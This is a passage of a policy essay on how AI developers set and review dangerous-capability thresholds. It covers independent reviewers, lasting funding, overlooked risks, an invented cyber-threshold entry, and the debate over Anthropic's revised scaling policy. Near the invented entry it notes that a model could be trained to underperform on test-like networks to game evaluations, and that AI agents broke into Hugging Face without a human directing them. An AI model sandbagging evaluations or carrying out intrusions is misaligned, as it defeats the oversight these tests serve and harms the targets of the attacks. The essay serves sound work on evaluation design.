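Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, describes the difficulties of independent review in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026. Reviewers see very sensitive information, so the company can't easily answer unfair criticism from them without revealing secrets. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety, and some employees may become major donors to the non-profits that could do the reviewing. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help new reviewers get started by promising to work with them.

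A reviewer who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. A government could charge every developer a fee to fund the reviews and choose the reviewers itself. Companies would lose some control over who sees their secrets, and the government would need staff who could tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

The work also needs lasting funding. The Pentagon's working groups disbanded after their programme lost most of its money. NNCTA's *A Vision for the Future*, written after a one-year pilot with a $4 million grant, proposed a permanent programme for assessing technologies. Programme managers would serve for one to three years and hire outside researchers, usually on contracts of six months to two years. Once the programme was established, 80 to 90 percent of its money would go to these contracts. Its directors could move money between technologies as priorities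 changed, and a central group of perhaps three to five scientists would study what makes a technology critical.

Short terms would bring in people with recent knowledge, but the person who chose an entry's parameter might leave before the entry came up for review.

NNCTA drew a lesson from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress for little more than two decades before it closed in 1995. People valued its reports, but too few members of Congress and their staff supported it, and its work, unlike that of Congress's auditors and budget analysts, was not tied to federal spending. NNCTA therefore proposed that government departments be its clients, perhaps by lending staff or sharing the cost of projects. This would give the programme users as well as money. The Pentagon's programme showed that money was not enough, since licensing officials continued to ignore its list after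 its budget doubled. But a client that pays part of the cost can also press for the answer it wants.

NNCTA did not design its programme to set AI thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute is probably AI's closest equivalent to such a standing body, although it tests models rather than writing the companies' thresholds. Companies could protect their own safety budgets more simply by making the minimum staffing promise that Williams and Freund suggested.

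Independent authors would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but they would know less than the companies. The European code used independent authors only in part: they chose the risks but not the capability tiers. It might be better for company engineers to describe what a model could do and how to test it, and for outsiders to decide how much capability is too much. How many deaths a society should risk in return for a better AI model isn't an engineering question, so a company's technical knowledge gives it no special claim to decide.

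Outside experts have their own interests. NNCTA considered becoming a society whose members elect new members, like the Jasons, a long-standing group of American science advisers. It decided against this partly because members might start to think alike and protect their own funding. It preferred to bring in people from industry, government and universities at the start of a project, halfway through and near the end. Researchers on the semiconductor project had expected companies to oppose one of their recommendations, but learned at the halfway meeting that the companies supported it.

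### Dangers nobody has listed

AI frameworks overlook some risks, much as the Pentagon's 1989 list would probably have omitted the missile makers' rayon fibre. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on their commitments to look for unknown risks, giving nine of them zero and the other three at most 10 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the frameworks also put less emphasis on some well-known risks, such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent.

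A few companies look for new risks. Nvidia interviews its engineers about early signs of danger. Meta holds workshops to identify new threats, but adds a threat to its list only if a model could help somebody carry it out from beginning to end.

AI developers could borrow methods from older industries. Ziosi and colleagues describe one where engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system. An AI developer might apply "more" to the number of copies that a customer can run. One agent that phones restaurants to book tables is harmless, but 50,000 copies phoning the emergency services would be harmful. A list organised by what a single model can do would not include this risk.

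An open call for nominations can attract too many candidates. The Pentagon received 800 nominations for its first list. OpenAI puts less developed concerns in its Research Categories, but these have no thresholds, so a concern can stay there indefinitely. A deadline would help. For instance, the company would have six months to turn each candidate into a full entry or publish its reasons for dropping it.

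### One cyber threshold written out in full

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 refers to "sufficient uplift" and harm "at severe scale". A tester can't determine from either phrase who the attackers are or how much help is sufficient. The table uses entirely invented details to show how an author might turn the threshold into a full entry.

| Part | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
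| Item | Helping a novice take over a company's computer network |
| Reason for listing | Lets small gangs shut down hospitals for ransom |
| Test | An outside laboratory recruits 40 IT support workers who have never hacked anything and randomly gives 20 of them the model, with its safeguards off. Each has five days to take over a copy of a network that the developer has not seen |
| Baseline | Both groups may use search engines and any AI model released before 2026 |
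| Parameter | At least six more people succeed with the model than without it |
| Person who acts | The developer's head of security, within three days of the result |
| Action | Restricts the model to approved customers and monitors all internal use until the laboratory confirms that the safeguards work |
| Grounds for removal | The laboratory publishes evidence that ordinary defences now stop such attacks |
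| Review date | 1 March and 1 September, and within 30 days of any serious attack that used AI; the entry stays in force until the authors replace it |

Two laboratories could follow these instructions and mostly agree, though chance would still affect their results. Suppose that no such workers would succeed without the model and 40 percent would succeed with it. On average, eight of the 20 would take over the network, but in about 13 percent of trials fewer than six would, and the model would fall below the threshold.

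Lowering the threshold from six successful workers to four would reduce the chance of missing the more capable model to about 2 percent. A much weaker model, which lets only 10 percent of workers succeed, would then cross the threshold in about 13 percent of trials instead of 1 percent. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but even this small trial takes up to 200 days of work for each model.

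The entry could become outdated in at least two ways. First, if every new model lets all 20 people succeed, the test no longer helps to decide which models need stronger safeguards. Second, the baseline could become misleading. Suppose the laboratory let both groups use the latest free models, and a year later nine people succeeded without the developer's model and 13 with it. The new model would pass because the difference is only four, even though more novices than ever could take over a network. Fixing the baseline at 2025 prevents this, but it may force a developer to restrict a model that adds little to what anyone can download.

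A developer could also game the entry by training the model to perform badly on anything that looks like a test network, or by splitting the ability between two products, one that finds flaws and one that exploits them. The laboratory may choose less able recruits if the developer is paying it. Its staff could test products together and vary the networks, but each fix makes the trial longer and more expensive.

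The entry's precision also makes it incomplete. It covers a person who wants to attack a network, but no such person directed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. That danger would need a separate entry.

### Whether to have fixed thresholds at all

Karnofsky objects to fixed thresholds for reasons beyond the difficulty of writing them. But he helped METR develop the idea behind the first company policies, and he still thinks one of Anthropic's thresholds did a lot of good. To make its models resist jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic needed help from across the company, including engineers who ran its products and staff who dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very like its policy.

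In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The policy's next thresholds, however, seemed to require security against state hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing or something close to it. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the models would take longer to reach the thresholds.

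He also describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds. Admitting that a model had crossed one would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or pause, which would have badly hurt the company and, in his view, done little for the public. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone", a period when a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic was in this position because its biology tests were inconclusive. Karnofsky argues that if a company paused during such a period, outsiders would think it alarmist and its rivals would benefit.

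He therefore prefers regular reports on the overall risk from a company's models, and a public list of safety goals that the company can realistically meet. A company that faces no drastic penalty for reporting a high risk should find it easier to be honest. He compares the goals to running a race, where a person will go faster by trying to beat a personal record than the world record.

Karnofsky was defending his own employer and work, but his account of the pressure is more believable because it doesn't flatter Anthropic, and it fits the incentives. Keeping the old policy and using its exception for careless competitors would not have solved the problem either. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk, whether or not it did.

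Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He compared it to a website that promises never to share private messages, changes its privacy policy a week later and then shares them. He also thought the promise had misled other people, some of whom had based their plans on the belief that Anthropic would be able to protect its models from foreign governments.

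Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", so outsiders must decide whether they trust the company's leaders. He expects Anthropic to excuse almost any release by pointing to its competitors' behaviour, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a long and costly pause. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR's director, Chris Painter, liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which each small increase in risk may seem acceptable because there is no fixed line.

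Karnofsky replies that the policy was not easy to change, since he had pushed for the new version for a year. But Anthropic then revised it four more times in under five months, so it may no longer be hard to change.

Habryka and Mowshowitz largely agree with Karnofsky that the old promise was unworkable, and both think it was right to admit this. They disagree about what should replace it. Habryka has given up on conditional promises and wants governments to act directly, for example by limiting the computing power companies can use for training.

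Regular reports can also go stale. Mowshowitz remarked that the one-month gap between the cut-off date and Anthropic's August 2026 report would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. The larger problem is that nobody has to do anything in response to a report. The same was true of the White House lists, which officials could read without changing their decisions.

The history of export controls gives Karnofsky some support, because officials kept using MTOPS for years after experts had declared it invalid. A company can keep thresholds without repeating that mistake if it treats them as a reason to examine a model more closely and ties them to actions it can afford. In the invented cyber entry, a model that crosses the threshold goes only to approved customers until an outside laboratory has checked the safeguards. The developer would lose some sales for a few weeks, which gives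 it much less reason to deny the result than an indefinite pause would. A full report could then cover what the test left out.

This would not be enough for a model that no available safeguard could make safe. If only one company stopped work on such a model, it would still fear losing to its competitors, so the duty to stop would have to apply to all of them. If governments had the political will, Karnofsky would favour something like the American system for approving medicines, in which developers would have to argue convincingly that their risks were low. Regulators would still need some threshold to decide which models required that argument.
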